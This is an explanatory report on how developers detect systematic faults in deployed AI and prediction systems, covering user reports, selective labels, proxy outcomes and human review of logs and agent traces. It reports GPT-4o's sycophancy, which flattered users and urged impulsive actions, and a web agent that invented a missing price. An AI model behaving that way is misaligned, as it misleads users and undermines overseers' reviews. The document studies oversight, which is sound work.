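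User reports can help detect faults even when the reporting rate is low. In the example near the start, a fault produced 10,000 faulty cases, and reviewers who sampled 1% of requests found 40 of them. If users reported 3.6% of the same cases, the developer would receive 360 reports, each from somebody who already suspected a fault. Reports can therefore reveal a fault that a small sample would miss, if users can recognise it and somebody reads what they send.

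Reports are much less reliable for judging how common a fault is or whom it affects. Suppose a fault harms 1,000 English speakers and 1,000 Vietnamese speakers, and the complaint form is in English. If 5% of the English speakers and 0.5% of the Vietnamese speakers complain, the developer receives 50 complaints from the first group and five from the second. The fault appears to harm ten times as many English speakers, although it harms the same number in each group.

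### Where people can report AI faults

Users can complain to the company through a feedback button or a support form, or in public, as Laurenzo did with an analysis of Claude Code's session logs. Public complaints can be effective when many people make them, and Anthropic has published two postmortems on declines in quality that users had complained about. However, many businesses put another company's model inside their own product, so the company that receives a complaint is often not the one that built the model. Rao and colleagues cite research showing that a developer learns how people use its model in these products only if the businesses pass the information on. Privacy law or a contract may prevent the businesses from sharing the logs that would explain the complaint.

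Several public databases collect AI incidents, including the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, the AI Incident Database and MIT's AI Incident Tracker. Their criteria differ, so their totals are hard to compare. One participant in the NIST workshops said that incidents "are so dependent on news coverage", which makes the databases better at collecting dramatic failures than dull ones. A chatbot that insults a celebrity will probably get an entry, but a benefits calculator that underpays one kind of household by a few dollars a month may never get one, even if it affects far more people. Another participant did not know where to report a model's behaviour, as opposed to a security flaw, and according to research cited by Rao and colleagues, there is no central body to receive such reports.

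The rules for driverless cars are stricter, because a standing NHTSA order requires companies to report certain crashes. On 23 January 2026, Waymo reported that one of its cars had struck a child near a school. NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026) records that the agency opened an investigation five days later based on that report. But NHTSA opened the school-bus investigation only after a media report, and its questions to Waymo include a separate category for incidents that the order did not require the company to report. A duty to report crashes does not expose a systematic error that has not yet caused one.

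All these channels rely on somebody deciding to speak up. A developer can avoid some of the resulting selection bias by asking people directly. *Patient safety in primary care* cites a survey of 2,582 patients in which 29% described negative effects of hospital care, and physicians judged 71% of those cases to be adverse events. An AI company could likewise contact a random sample of users a week after a conversation and ask what happened when they followed the advice. It would hear from people who would never have filed a complaint, and it could calculate a rate because it would know how many people it had asked. Some users would not reply, and others would not know whether the advice had been good.

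## Do the records show the true outcome?

A developer can store every input and output and still have no evidence of error if the log lacks the true outcome. The system's own decisions may prevent anyone from observing that outcome, or it may not be known until years later. The developer may have recorded a poor substitute for it, or the system may have changed the outcome it was supposed to predict.

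### Outcomes that nobody can observe

A bank learns whether an applicant repays only if it grants the loan. Researchers call this problem selective labels. The system's decisions determine which cases have a recorded outcome. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) gives examples from courts and hospitals. A court sees whether a defendant reoffends before trial only if a judge releases them, and a hospital has a definitive diagnosis only for the patients it tested.

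Suppose a model approves 600 of 1,000 loan applicants, of whom 5% default. It refuses the other 400, of whom 300 would have repaid.

| Decision | Would repay | Would default |
|---|---|---|
| Approved | 570 | 30 |
| Refused | 300 | 100 |

The log contains outcomes only for the first row, so it shows 95% success. The model was actually wrong about the 30 who defaulted and the 300 it should have approved:

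(30 + 300) / 1,000 = 33%

The bank cannot work out the model's error rate from its log, however detailed the log is. The model may have been right about every refusal or wrong about every one, so the error rate could be anywhere from 3% to 43%. *Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels* (2021) makes the general point that average error cannot be determined from such data without further assumptions.

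If the bank approved a random 20 of the 400 refused applicants, it could expect about 15 of them to repay. If exactly 15 repaid, the 95% interval for the share of wrong refusals would run from 53% to 89%, which would put the overall error rate between about 24% and 39%. Even this rough estimate would be enough to show that the 95% success rate was misleading.

A lender can wrongly refuse some applicants without making a systematic error. A quarter of the refused applicants would have defaulted, five times the rate among those approved, and a lender that earns little on each loan may be right to refuse such a group. The systematic error might be refusing recent immigrants with no credit history, if they made up 100 of the 400 and 95 of them would have repaid. A random 20 of the 400 would include only about five of these immigrants, so the bank would have to sample them more heavily to find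 the pattern.

Lenders have a cheaper method, called reject inference, which fills in the missing outcomes with predictions based on the applicants they approved. It fails if the refused applicants differ from the approved ones in ways that the log doesn't show. For example, a loan officer may have turned someone down because their story seemed inconsistent, and *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) explains that nobody can adjust for an unrecorded factor. A fuller log would help, but *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova, 2018) argues that the standard corrections often fail even when the data include everything the decision-makers knew. Many corrections give extra weight to approved cases that resemble the refused ones, and there may be no such cases if the bank applies a strict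 cut-off.

Retraining can make the problem worse. Valdrighi and colleagues construct an example in which every applicant would repay, but the model accepts only one type, who make up 10% of the total. Everyone it accepts repays, so retraining on those cases raises its confidence as high as its design allows, both that this type will repay and that the other 90% would default. Throughout, the bank's log would show every loan repaid. The example uses a deliberately crude model with a single adjustable number.

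### Outcomes that arrive late

Even the approved loans take years to produce an outcome. Suppose the 30 defaults occur over three years, only three of them in the first six months. After six months the log would show 99.5% success. If an update doubled the default rate, the log would show six early defaults in the next 600 loans, and a difference of three could easily be due to chance.

A careless comparison could even make the updated model look better when it is worse. Its six-month-old loans would show 99% success, while the old model's three-year-old loans would show 95%, because the updated model's borrowers had had less time to default. The bank can avoid this by comparing loans of the same age, but if it replaces its model every year, it will retire each version long before it knows how well that version worked.

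Developers therefore use proxy outcomes that they can record sooner, such as a missed payment in the second month, but proxies carry a different risk.

### When cost stood in for health

A study of American hospital patients shows how a proxy can hide a fault in a system whose predictions seem accurate. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined commercial software that selected patients for extra care, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. By industry estimates, health systems applied tools of this kind to about 200 million people in the United States each year. The software was supposed to find the patients with the greatest health needs, but it predicted the cost of each patient's care. Obermeyer told Scientific American (*Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm*) that cost summarises needs efficiently, is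 available in many datasets and requires no cleaning.

Black and White patients with the same risk score went on to have similar healthcare costs. At the median score, Black patients cost $5,147 a year and White patients $4,995. In the top 5% of scores, the figures were $35,541 and $34,059. The software did not use race as an input, and comparing its predictions with the recorded outcome, cost, would have revealed little sign of racial bias.

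The researchers found the bias by linking the scores to health records, including diagnoses, laboratory results and blood pressure. They had data on 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at one large academic hospital. Patients in the top 3% of scores qualified for the programme automatically. At that threshold, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and White patients 3.8. Among patients with the same number of conditions, care for Black patients cost $1,801 less per year. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons, including poorer access to transport, less trust in doctors and discrimination. Because the hospital spent less on Black patients than on equally ill White patients, an accurate forecast of cost was bound to underestimate Black patients' needs.

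The researchers then simulated a fairer selection by replacing healthier White patients with sicker Black patients until the difference in health at the threshold disappeared. This raised from 17.7% to 46.5% the share of Black patients among those who qualified automatically.

Human review had corrected little of this. Doctors received background information on patients above the 55th percentile and could consider them for the programme. Of the patients enrolled, 19.2% were Black, while random selection among patients with similar scores would have produced 18.3%.

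The choice of proxy had a large effect. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group when the researchers trained a model to predict total cost, and 26.7% when they trained one to predict chronic conditions. The software's manufacturer repeated the original analysis on 3.7 million patients and confirmed the bias. At the same scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients. Predicting a combination of health and cost reduced that excess by 84%, to 7,758.

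The number of chronic conditions is also a proxy, because a condition enters the record only after someone diagnoses it. If Black patients see doctors less often, they probably have more undiagnosed conditions, so the true gap may be larger than the study found.

The case gives some support for keeping fuller records, since the hospital already had the health data, but more detailed cost records would not have exposed the bias. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* later tested a method for comparing candidate outcomes, which works only for outcomes that have been recorded. It reported that 1,024 patients, 3% of its dataset, were enough to identify the less biased outcome.

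### When ratings stood in for good answers

OpenAI had a similar problem with user ratings in April 2025, when it updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them when it should not have. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

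The update combined several changes to training, including a new reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also believes that user feedback probably amplified the shift, because people sometimes favour agreeable answers. OpenAI called this an early assessment and did not publish tests of each change alone, so it is uncertain how much the ratings contributed.

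Before launch, OpenAI tested the update offline on prepared questions, and the results generally looked good. The company then ran A/B tests, which give different versions to different groups of users and compare the results. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees, reports that one candidate, known internally as HH, stood out because users preferred its answers and were more likely to return to ChatGPT each day.

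Expert testers were less happy, and some told the company that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI wrote that its hands-on testing had not explicitly flagged sycophancy, and that some testers were more concerned about tone and style. But employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had found HH too eager to validate users and had set up a chat channel to discuss sycophancy. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process, although Anthropic had developed one in 2022.

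OpenAI weighed the testers' impressions against favourable figures and chose to launch. The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Users immediately complained of absurd flattery. When one jokingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", ChatGPT replied that the idea "has potential". Late on Sunday, OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

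The rollback did not remove the fault entirely. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had written that the "last couple of" updates were too sycophantic, and the March version that users went back to was one of those updates.

The A/B tests could not expose the fault because they measured success in much the same way as the new reward signal. Suppose 10% of requests ask for an opinion on a weak idea. Honest answers to these requests get a thumbs-up 50% of the time, and flattering answers 80%. All other answers get one 70% of the time, whichever version writes them. The honest version's approval rate is 68% and the flattering version's is 71%:

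0.10 × 50% + 0.90 × 70% = 68%

0.10 × 80% + 0.90 × 70% = 71%

The log would record the fault as an improvement of three points. With a million ratings for each version, the margin of error would be about a tenth of a point, so more data would only make the developer more confident in the wrong conclusion.

Return visits had the same weakness. OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had already surveyed more than 4,000 ChatGPT users and followed 981 people for a month. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the people who used ChatGPT most had, on average, the worst mental and social outcomes. Heavy use may have caused these outcomes, or unhappy people may use ChatGPT more, but a measure based on return visits counts these users as successes in both cases.

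Lambert (2025), in *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, suggests that the update may have been a better assistant for most purposes and failed only at personal reflection and debate. If so, the average rating might have been broadly right without revealing a systematic error in the conversations where flattery did the most harm.

The conversations could have provided better evidence than the ratings, but at the time OpenAI's investigators were looking for problems such as fraud and foreign influence, and not yet for signs of psychological distress. After releasing GPT-5 in August 2025, the company analysed a sample of conversations and found possible signs of psychosis or mania in 0.07% of users, equivalent to about 560,000 people.

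### What a thumbs-up can reveal

Later experiments support the idea that users can prefer a less accurate assistant. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) gave about 400 people one of four versions of GPT-5.4-mini. On a test in which a simulated user kept pressing for a wrong answer, the version instructed to put accuracy first scored 81.9%, the ordinary version 59.6%, and the most sycophantic 8.7%. Participants rated the accurate version significantly less respectful and less satisfying than the others. However, among the half of participants who used the assistant to revise emails, the quality of the final drafts did not differ detectably between versions.

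However, the sycophantic versions did not get significantly better ratings than the ordinary one. Participants seem to have penalised disagreement more than they rewarded extra flattery. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* found a clearer preference for sycophancy in a 2026 experiment where people could compare versions. Of 500 participants who talked to a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging assistant, 54.6% chose to continue with the sycophantic one. They tended to say it understood them best, but were no more likely than others to say it gave the most useful advice.

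User ratings can miss harm to the user. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to classify more than 500,000 Claude conversations that users had rated. Conversations that risked distorting the user's beliefs or taking over personal decisions received thumbs-up more often than average, as did those in which users appeared to have adopted false beliefs. But approval was well below average when users had acted on the AI's advice or words in ways that conflicted with their values, often because they had already expressed regret.

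The exact rates are uncertain because the ratings covered whole conversations and the classifier made mistakes. Still, the contrast makes sense, because users have no reason to complain about a falsehood they believe, as with Wu's invented news digest. So a thumbs-down is useful evidence that something went wrong, but a thumbs-up is much weaker evidence that the conversation was free of errors.

### Outcomes that the system changes

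A correct prediction can look wrong if someone acts on it. Feng, Gossmann and colleagues (2022), in *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms*, describe how this happens in hospitals. A model predicts that a patient is at high risk, doctors give preventive treatment, and the predicted event never occurs.

Suppose a model flags 100 patients as likely to return to hospital within a month, and 50 of them would return without follow-up. Nurses follow up with all 100 and prevent 80% of the returns, so only ten patients come back. In the log, the model appears to have been right about 10% of the patients it flagged, when the correct figure is 50%, and it would appear even less accurate if the nurses prevented more returns.

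Now suppose the model gets worse, so that only 20 of the 100 flagged patients would have returned without help. With the same follow-up, four return. A manager who looks only at flagged patients sees returns fall from ten to four and may conclude that the programme has improved. But the 30 patients the model now misses go home without follow-up, and their returns appear among the patients it classified as safe. A reviewer has to check both groups to notice the fault.

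One correction uses the flagged patients who did not get follow-up. If nurses reached 80 of the 100 flagged patients and 10 of the other 20 returned, the hospital could estimate that half of all 100 would have returned without help. *Designing monitoring strategies for deployed machine learning algorithms* (2023), which also uses hospital readmission as its example, warns that ordinary accuracy measures are biased unless they account for who received treatment. But the correction works only if the log records why some patients got follow-up and others did not. If nurses skipped patients who looked well, the 20 would be healthier than the rest and the estimate would be too low.

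The correction also becomes harder as staff trust the model more. If they treat everyone it flags, no untreated high-risk patients are left for comparison. In simulations, Feng and colleagues found that excessive trust could make a decline in the model's performance take longer to detect.

Acting on a wrong prediction can also make it look right. If a bank charges a borrower more interest because its model predicts a default, the higher payments may cause one. Obermeyer and colleagues note that recorded crime depends partly on how closely the police watch a group. A prediction that sends more officers to a neighbourhood can therefore lead them to record more offences there, even if the area has no more crime than others.

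### Following up a random sample

Random follow-up is the most direct remedy for selective labels, but it can harm both the bank and borrowers. In the loan example, about five of the 20 extra borrowers would default. If the bank lost $5,000 on each default, it would lose $25,000 in total, less the interest from the 15 who repaid. The five borrowers would have debts they could not pay and damaged credit records. The bank could limit the harm by offering smaller loans, but people who repay a small loan might default on a large one. It could instead approve only applicants just below the cut-off, but then it would learn nothing about those far below it.

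Some decisions, such as whether to release defendants whom judges consider dangerous, are too serious to randomise. Researchers can instead use differences between judges. If cases are assigned to judges more or less at random, a lenient judge's records will include outcomes for some defendants whom a stricter judge would have detained. There will still be no outcomes for defendants whom every judge would detain. De-Arteaga and colleagues propose using consistent expert decisions to fill in some of the missing outcomes. This is reasonable where the experts are reliable, but experts can also be consistent because they share a prejudice.

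If a developer cannot run a random trial, they can use the method of Valdrighi and colleagues, who train their model on known outcomes for accepted applicants and a pessimistic estimate for refused ones. In a lending simulation, this performed nearly as well as training on every applicant's true outcome. The method needs a believable range for the chance that a refused applicant would repay, and its worst-case guarantee is weak if the bank knows almost nothing about that chance.

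### Measuring the outcome independently

An outcome measure helps detect a fault only if the cause of the fault hasn't also distorted the measure. Health records were a useful check on the hospital software because they measured illness more directly than spending did. For chatbots, one option is to have someone other than the user judge the answer. Lambert quotes the AI researcher John Schulman's view that sycophancy probably arises when the same person writes the prompt and rates the response. An outside rater has no reason to prefer an answer because it flatters the user. But the rater knows less about what the user needed, and may have to read a private conversation.

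In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement on the episode, OpenAI admitted that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and promised to give long-term satisfaction more weight. Asking users later gives them time to regret a message they sent or a decision they made, but it may not help those who still believe something false. In Sharma and colleagues' study, most users who acted on distorted beliefs expressed continued belief rather than regret.

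Sometimes the true outcome will never exist. If doctors end treatment because a patient seems unlikely to recover, nobody can find out whether the patient would have recovered. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) uses experts' estimates of what would have happened, and evaluates those cases separately from the ones with known outcomes. The separation matters because the experts may share the doctors' pessimism.

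### Comparison groups

A comparison group can show whether people do better with the system than without it. Liu, Raji and colleagues (2025) argue in *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* that developers should evaluate deployed prediction systems this way, because accurate predictions do not guarantee better results. In a six-year randomised trial at Georgia State University, data-based advice to students raised graduation rates by seven percentage points. In another trial, caseworkers at employment services largely ignored a tool that recommended programmes for jobseekers, so a log of its recommendations could not have shown whether they were any good.

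Such trials are slow and can raise serious ethical problems. In the readmission example, the hospital could withhold follow-up from a random ten of the 100 flagged patients. About five would return instead of one, so the hospital would cause about four avoidable readmissions to get a rough estimate of the model's accuracy. That is hard to justify once it knows that follow-up works. Testing before release is safer, because the hospital can run the model without showing staff its predictions and see what happens under ordinary care. This gives a good starting estimate, but it can't detect a decline that begins after staff start using the model.

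Nor does a comparison group repair a bad outcome measure, as OpenAI's A/B tests showed.

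## Do reviewers notice less when they are shown more?

Even a log that contains the true outcome is useful only if somebody notices what it shows. Critics of full logging argue that every extra detail makes this less likely, because reviewers must read more irrelevant material to find the fault. Defenders reply that the same details help reviewers choose which cases to read. Both effects can occur, and a short formula shows which matters more in a given case.

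### What determines how many faults a review finds

E = R × q × s

E is the number of faulty cases that reviewers recognise, R is the number of cases they review, q is the share of those cases that are faulty, and s is the reviewers' sensitivity. In a random sample, q is about equal to the fault's prevalence, but it can be much higher in a sample chosen for suspicious features.

Storing more data changes none of these quantities by itself. If a developer doubles the log but reviewers still see the same cases on the same screen, they will find the same faults. The extra data helps if the developer uses it to select better cases, which raises q. It does harm if reviewers have to read all of it and so review fewer cases (a lower R) or miss more of the faults in them (a lower s).

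Suppose reviewers have time to read 500 short records, or 250 records that are twice as long.

| | R | q | s | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short records, random sample | 500 | 0.8% | 0.5 | 2 |
| Long records, random sample | 250 | 0.8% | 0.5 | 1 |
| Long records, better selection | 250 | 4% | 0.5 | 5 |

Selection needs to raise q only to 1.6% to make up for the slower reading. Greater sensitivity could hardly make up for it, because even reviewers who recognised every fault would find only two in 250 random cases, so selection usually offers the largest gains. In the goblin case, a reviewer who used the stored personality setting to read only Nerdy responses would have raised q about 27-fold.

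A fuller record can also raise s from zero, as stored audio does for misheard sentences. Once a fault is detectable, sensitivity depends on how common the fault is, what reviewers expect to find and what else is on the screen. Psychologists have tested all three factors.

### Rare faults

People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. Wolfe and colleagues demonstrated it in 2005 by having people search images for a target. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* reports that people missed 7% of targets when 50% of the images contained one, and 30% when 1% did.

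People also tend to miss kinds of target that rarely appear. *The Ultra-Rare-Item Effect* used millions of searches from Airport Scanner, a smartphone game in which players look for illegal items in luggage. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Some of the difference may come from practice, since players had seldom seen the rarest items. Log reviewers would also have little practice with rare faults. Someone whose sample is 10% faulty overall could still be poor at spotting a kind of fault that occurs once in a thousand cases.

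Good selection therefore gives reviewers more faults to find and makes them more likely to notice each one. With the figures from 2005, reviewers would find on average 0.7 faults in 100 random cases at 1% prevalence, and 46.5 in 100 selected cases at 50%. The selected sample contains 50 times as many faults, and reviewers notice 93% of them instead of 70%.

People miss rare targets partly because their attention drifts. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) measured how often 60 people's thoughts drifted during searches, and concluded in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* that this was the main cause of the misses. People may also stop searching too soon when they rarely find anything.

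### Unexpected faults

A reviewer can look straight at a fault and not notice it. Inattentional blindness is the failure to notice something visible but unexpected while concentrating on another task. In 2013, Drew and colleagues asked 24 radiologists to search lung scans for nodules, which are small abnormal growths, and inserted a picture of a gorilla 48 times the size of an average nodule. *Inattentional blindness in medicine* (Hults, Ding and colleagues, 2024) recounts that 20 of the 24 missed the gorilla, and that eye tracking showed more than half of those 20 had looked directly at it.

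An experiment with written reports is closer to log review. Kates, Perche and colleagues (2021), in *Don't blink*, gave 90 physicians 12 minutes to read four radiology reports and describe any abnormalities. One report contained an out-of-place sentence. For 44 of the physicians, it was a line from the television series *Doctor Who*, and 75% of them noticed it. For the other 46, it reported a normal eye examination in the middle of a passage about bones, and only 22% noticed it. Some may have seen the sentence but not thought it worth mentioning. The result is still worrying for log review, because a language model's mistakes usually resemble the surrounding text much more than a line from *Doctor Who* does.

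Expertise does not reliably keep people from missing unexpected things. Kates and colleagues found no significant difference between senior physicians and trainees. In Robson and Tangen's *The invisible 800-pound gorilla* (2023), professional fingerprint analysts were more likely than novices to miss a large gorilla inside a print. Robson and Tangen think this is probably because experts learn to filter out what is irrelevant to the comparison. But in a simulated traffic stop that Hults and colleagues describe, 33% of experienced police officers missed a gun on the dashboard, compared with 58% of trainees. Experts may do better when the unexpected thing is part of their field.

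Some of the medical evidence is weaker than it looks. Hults and colleagues reviewed 14 articles and found that most did not clearly show inattentional blindness, often because participants had reason to expect something unusual. Many of the groups were also small. The remedy for missed faults depends on why reviewers missed them. Tests of attention help predict who will miss rare targets they are looking for, but hardly predict who will notice something unexpected. Hiring more vigilant reviewers may therefore not help with faults that nobody has thought of.

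Two studies of surgery in the same review tested whether extra information on a screen makes people notice less. In one, trainees guided a probe through a model head. Of those who worked without image guidance, 9 of 10 noticed a stray surgical clip, compared with 14 of 40 who had guidance. In the other, surgeons only watched a video, and an overlay made little difference to whether they noticed a swab at the edge of the picture. Having to count the movements of two instruments had a larger effect. Of the surgeons who counted, 3 of 39 noticed the swab, compared with 16 of 34 who simply watched. This suggests that extra information does most harm when reviewers have to do something with it.

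### Information overload

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) provides the best-known evidence that showing people more can make them miss a mistake. In four experiments, 3,800 people estimated apartment prices with help from a statistical model. Everyone saw the same facts about each apartment and the same prediction. Some also saw the model's formula, which added $350,000 for every bathroom.

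The formula made the model badly overprice an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. People who saw the formula could have worked out why, yet they corrected the price less than people who saw only the prediction. The same thing happened in a second experiment with lower prices. For ordinary apartments, seeing a simple formula did not significantly change how closely people followed the model.

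The researchers suspected information overload, in which people have more to take in than they can process and so overlook something important. The extra numbers might have distracted participants from the odd combination of rooms. Two results support this explanation:

- When people estimated every price before they saw the model, the formula did no detectable harm.
- When a message pointed out the unusual combination, people corrected the prices more, and the formula again made no significant difference.

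Another possible cause was that people who understood the formula had predicted a high price themselves and then stuck to it. The fourth experiment left out that prediction step, and showing the formula still did harm when there was no message. Overload is therefore a good explanation, although nobody measured it directly. The participants were members of the public pricing apartments, and experts who review logs every day might learn to ignore the formula.

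### People who check AI answers

Recent experiments with language models give a more mixed picture. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) showed people answers to difficult science and mathematics problems, half of them wrong, and paid them for each correct judgement. Five groups of 25 people saw different amounts of supporting material. In terms of reviewing, the results were:

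| What people saw with the question | Wrong answers they rejected (sensitivity) | Right answers they accepted (specificity) |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 45.8% | 60.4% |
| Answer and full reasoning | 46.0% | 75.0% |
| Answer and summary of the reasoning | 49.0% | 66.0% |
| Answer and arguments for it | 42.0% | 74.0% |
| Answer and arguments for and against it | 53.1% | 67.7% |

In the study by Palod and colleagues, showing people the full reasoning left sensitivity almost unchanged and improved specificity. The results for full reasoning therefore don't support their conclusion that reasoning persuades people to accept answers whether or not they are correct. Sensitivity was highest when people saw arguments on both sides, but each group judged only about 100 wrong answers, so the gain of seven percentage points could easily be due to chance.

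The benefit also depended on what people knew. Those who said they could not solve a problem judged 47% of answers correctly with no explanation and 59% with the full reasoning. Those who said they already knew the answer judged 80% correctly with no explanation and 64% with the full reasoning, though this group was small. A domain expert may therefore gain less from seeing the full reasoning than a general reviewer.

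People find long traces unpleasant to read. Participants in *When the Chain Breaks* (2026) called them too long, repetitive and badly organised. In *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?* (2025), raw reasoning from the model DeepSeek R1 caused more mental effort and frustration than summaries or explanations. But this extra effort does not necessarily make people less accurate. Participants in Palod and colleagues' experiment rated the full reasoning the least helpful, but it did not lead them to accept more wrong answers.

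### People who check agents

An agent's record is harder to check because it contains actions as well as arguments. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies, each with 12 people, of Magentic-UI, a web-browsing agent. In the first study, people asked it how much a family would save by buying annual passes to an aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong result. In six, the agent had made up an estimate because it could not find the child's ticket price, and only three of the users noticed. The record showed each step, but many people found it repetitive and focused on the final answer.

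The second study compared three shorter displays. "Flowchart" showed the agent's steps, "Citation" linked the agent's answer to evidence, and "Specification" listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Reviewers made 23 judgements of wrong answers with each display.

| Display | Wrong answers recognised | Average time per case | Relative yield of 10 hours' review |
|---|---|---|---|
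| Flowchart | 9 of 23 (39%) | 391 seconds | 36 |
| Citation | 12 of 23 (52%) | 390 seconds | 48 |
| Specification | 15 of 23 (65%) | 525 seconds | 45 |

The last column shows how many faults a person would find in ten hours if every case were faulty, calculated by multiplying the number of cases they could review by the sensitivity. Specification had the highest sensitivity, but it was so much slower that people using Citation would have found about as many faults in the same time. The ranking is uncertain because the displays covered different tasks and people were thinking aloud. But the calculation shows why a developer should measure a new display by faults found per hour as well as by accuracy.

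For the third study, the researchers built a display around the requirements and assumptions. People found errors faster with it, but their overall accuracy did not improve meaningfully. When they missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right. A neat display may therefore help most when the developer uses the time it saves to review more cases.

Confidence was an equally poor guide in *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), in which 36 people supervised a coding agent. Their confidence stayed about the same across tasks, although the share of defects they found varied widely. They ran tests and inspected the results, but did not produce the evidence that would have exposed a hidden defect. A manager would learn little about how many defects reviewers missed by counting the logs they opened or asking how sure they are.

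### Automation bias and alert fatigue

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a system's suggestion even when it is wrong. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) describes how people also lean towards a judgement they have already seen and become less watchful as they get used to a system that usually works. In Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' second study, people often accepted a wrong answer because the agent's steps looked reasonable. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) found that people who agreed more with a model's conclusion were less likely to notice flaws in its reasoning. Agreement may have made them careless, or people who missed the flaws may have had no reason to disagree.

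In log review, the same bias can arise from the agent's own account of its work or from a scanner's result. If reviewers read "no fault found" before they read the case, their judgment is no longer independent. In the apartment experiments, people who had the model's help priced ordinary apartments better than people without it, but they priced an unusual two-bathroom apartment worse. Help that improves average accuracy can therefore make people worse at catching the cases where that help is wrong.

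Alert fatigue is a decline in people's response to warnings after they have seen too many, especially false or unimportant ones. The term is common in hospitals, where prescribing software warns doctors about possible drug interactions and doctors dismiss many of the warnings. A high dismissal rate doesn't prove fatigue, because if 90% of warnings are irrelevant to the patient, a doctor who dismisses 90% may be judging every one correctly. A doctor shows fatigue if they dismiss a warning they would have acted on had there been fewer.

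Too many alerts can reduce the number of faults found even if reviewers stay fully attentive. Suppose a team can check 100 alerts a week, and its scanner produces 100, of which 30 are real faults. The developer then adds a rule that produces another 100 alerts, of which five are real. If the team checks a random half of the 200, it will see about 17 or 18 real faults instead of 30, because q has fallen from 30% to 17.5%. If the false alarms also make reviewers careless, s will fall as well. The team could avoid the loss caused by the lower q by checking the original scanner's alerts before the new ones.

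### How far the experiments apply to stored logs

Most of these experiments varied what people saw, how often a target appeared or what else people had to do. They are good evidence against displaying the whole log by default. None of them varied how much data a developer stored, so they are weak evidence against keeping the log. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest hiding a model's workings until someone asks for them, and a developer can do the same with most of a log.

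Log reviewers can also search the text, return to an earlier case and ask a colleague, advantages that people in experiments often lack. In older studies of vigilance, the signal appeared only briefly. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out that a medical image stays on the screen until the reader moves on, and the same is true of a log. But people in most search experiments knew exactly what they were looking for, while a log reviewer may have to recognise a fault that nobody has described.

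The most important difference is that systematic errors recur. An airport screener who misses one gun has failed, but a log reviewer can miss most examples of a fault and still discover it. Suppose a sample contains 15 examples and the reviewer recognises each with a probability of only 27%, the rate for the rarest items in the airport game. The chance of missing all 15 is less than 1%:

(1 − 0.27)¹⁵ ≈ 0.009

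Reading more examples makes up for missed ones only if the misses are independent. A tired reviewer who misses one case may catch the next, but a reviewer who doesn't regard something as a fault will pass every example of it. For systematic errors, a wrong expectation is therefore more dangerous than a lapse of attention, and reading more examples does little to correct it.

These limits matter because human review is common. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study of 86 deployed systems in which 74% relied mainly on human evaluation. It also cites a comparison of two systems whose accuracy without human help differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same reliability, people had to review 39.2% of the first system's cases and 29.6% of the second's. The second system was probably better at identifying its doubtful cases. If so, choosing which cases to review would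 again be the main way to save reviewers' time. Rao and colleagues list the right balance between automated monitoring and human checks as an open question.

### Planted faults

A developer can measure reviewers' sensitivity by adding cases with known faults to the cases they review and counting how many they find. Airports do this with software that projects pictures of guns or explosives into X-ray images of real luggage. Screeners learn immediately that the threat was artificial, and those whose monthly results are too low have to take more training.

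If reviewers find 24 of 40 planted faults, their estimated sensitivity is 60%, with a 95% interval of about 45% to 74%. That is precise enough to show that a sample may contain faults even when reviewers find none. But the estimate applies only to faults like the planted ones. In Kates and colleagues' experiment, the same kind of test would have put physicians' sensitivity at 75% or 22%, depending on which sentence the researchers had inserted. A developer should therefore plant copies of real past faults and avoid anything conspicuous.

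Planted faults may also make reviewers better at finding real ones. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) had students search for a letter T among similar shapes. The T appeared in 10% of the images. When the researchers added extra images that all contained a T and told the students afterwards where it was, the students found more of the other Ts without raising more false alarms. An earlier version of this method by Wolfe and colleagues had increased false alarms, according to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*.

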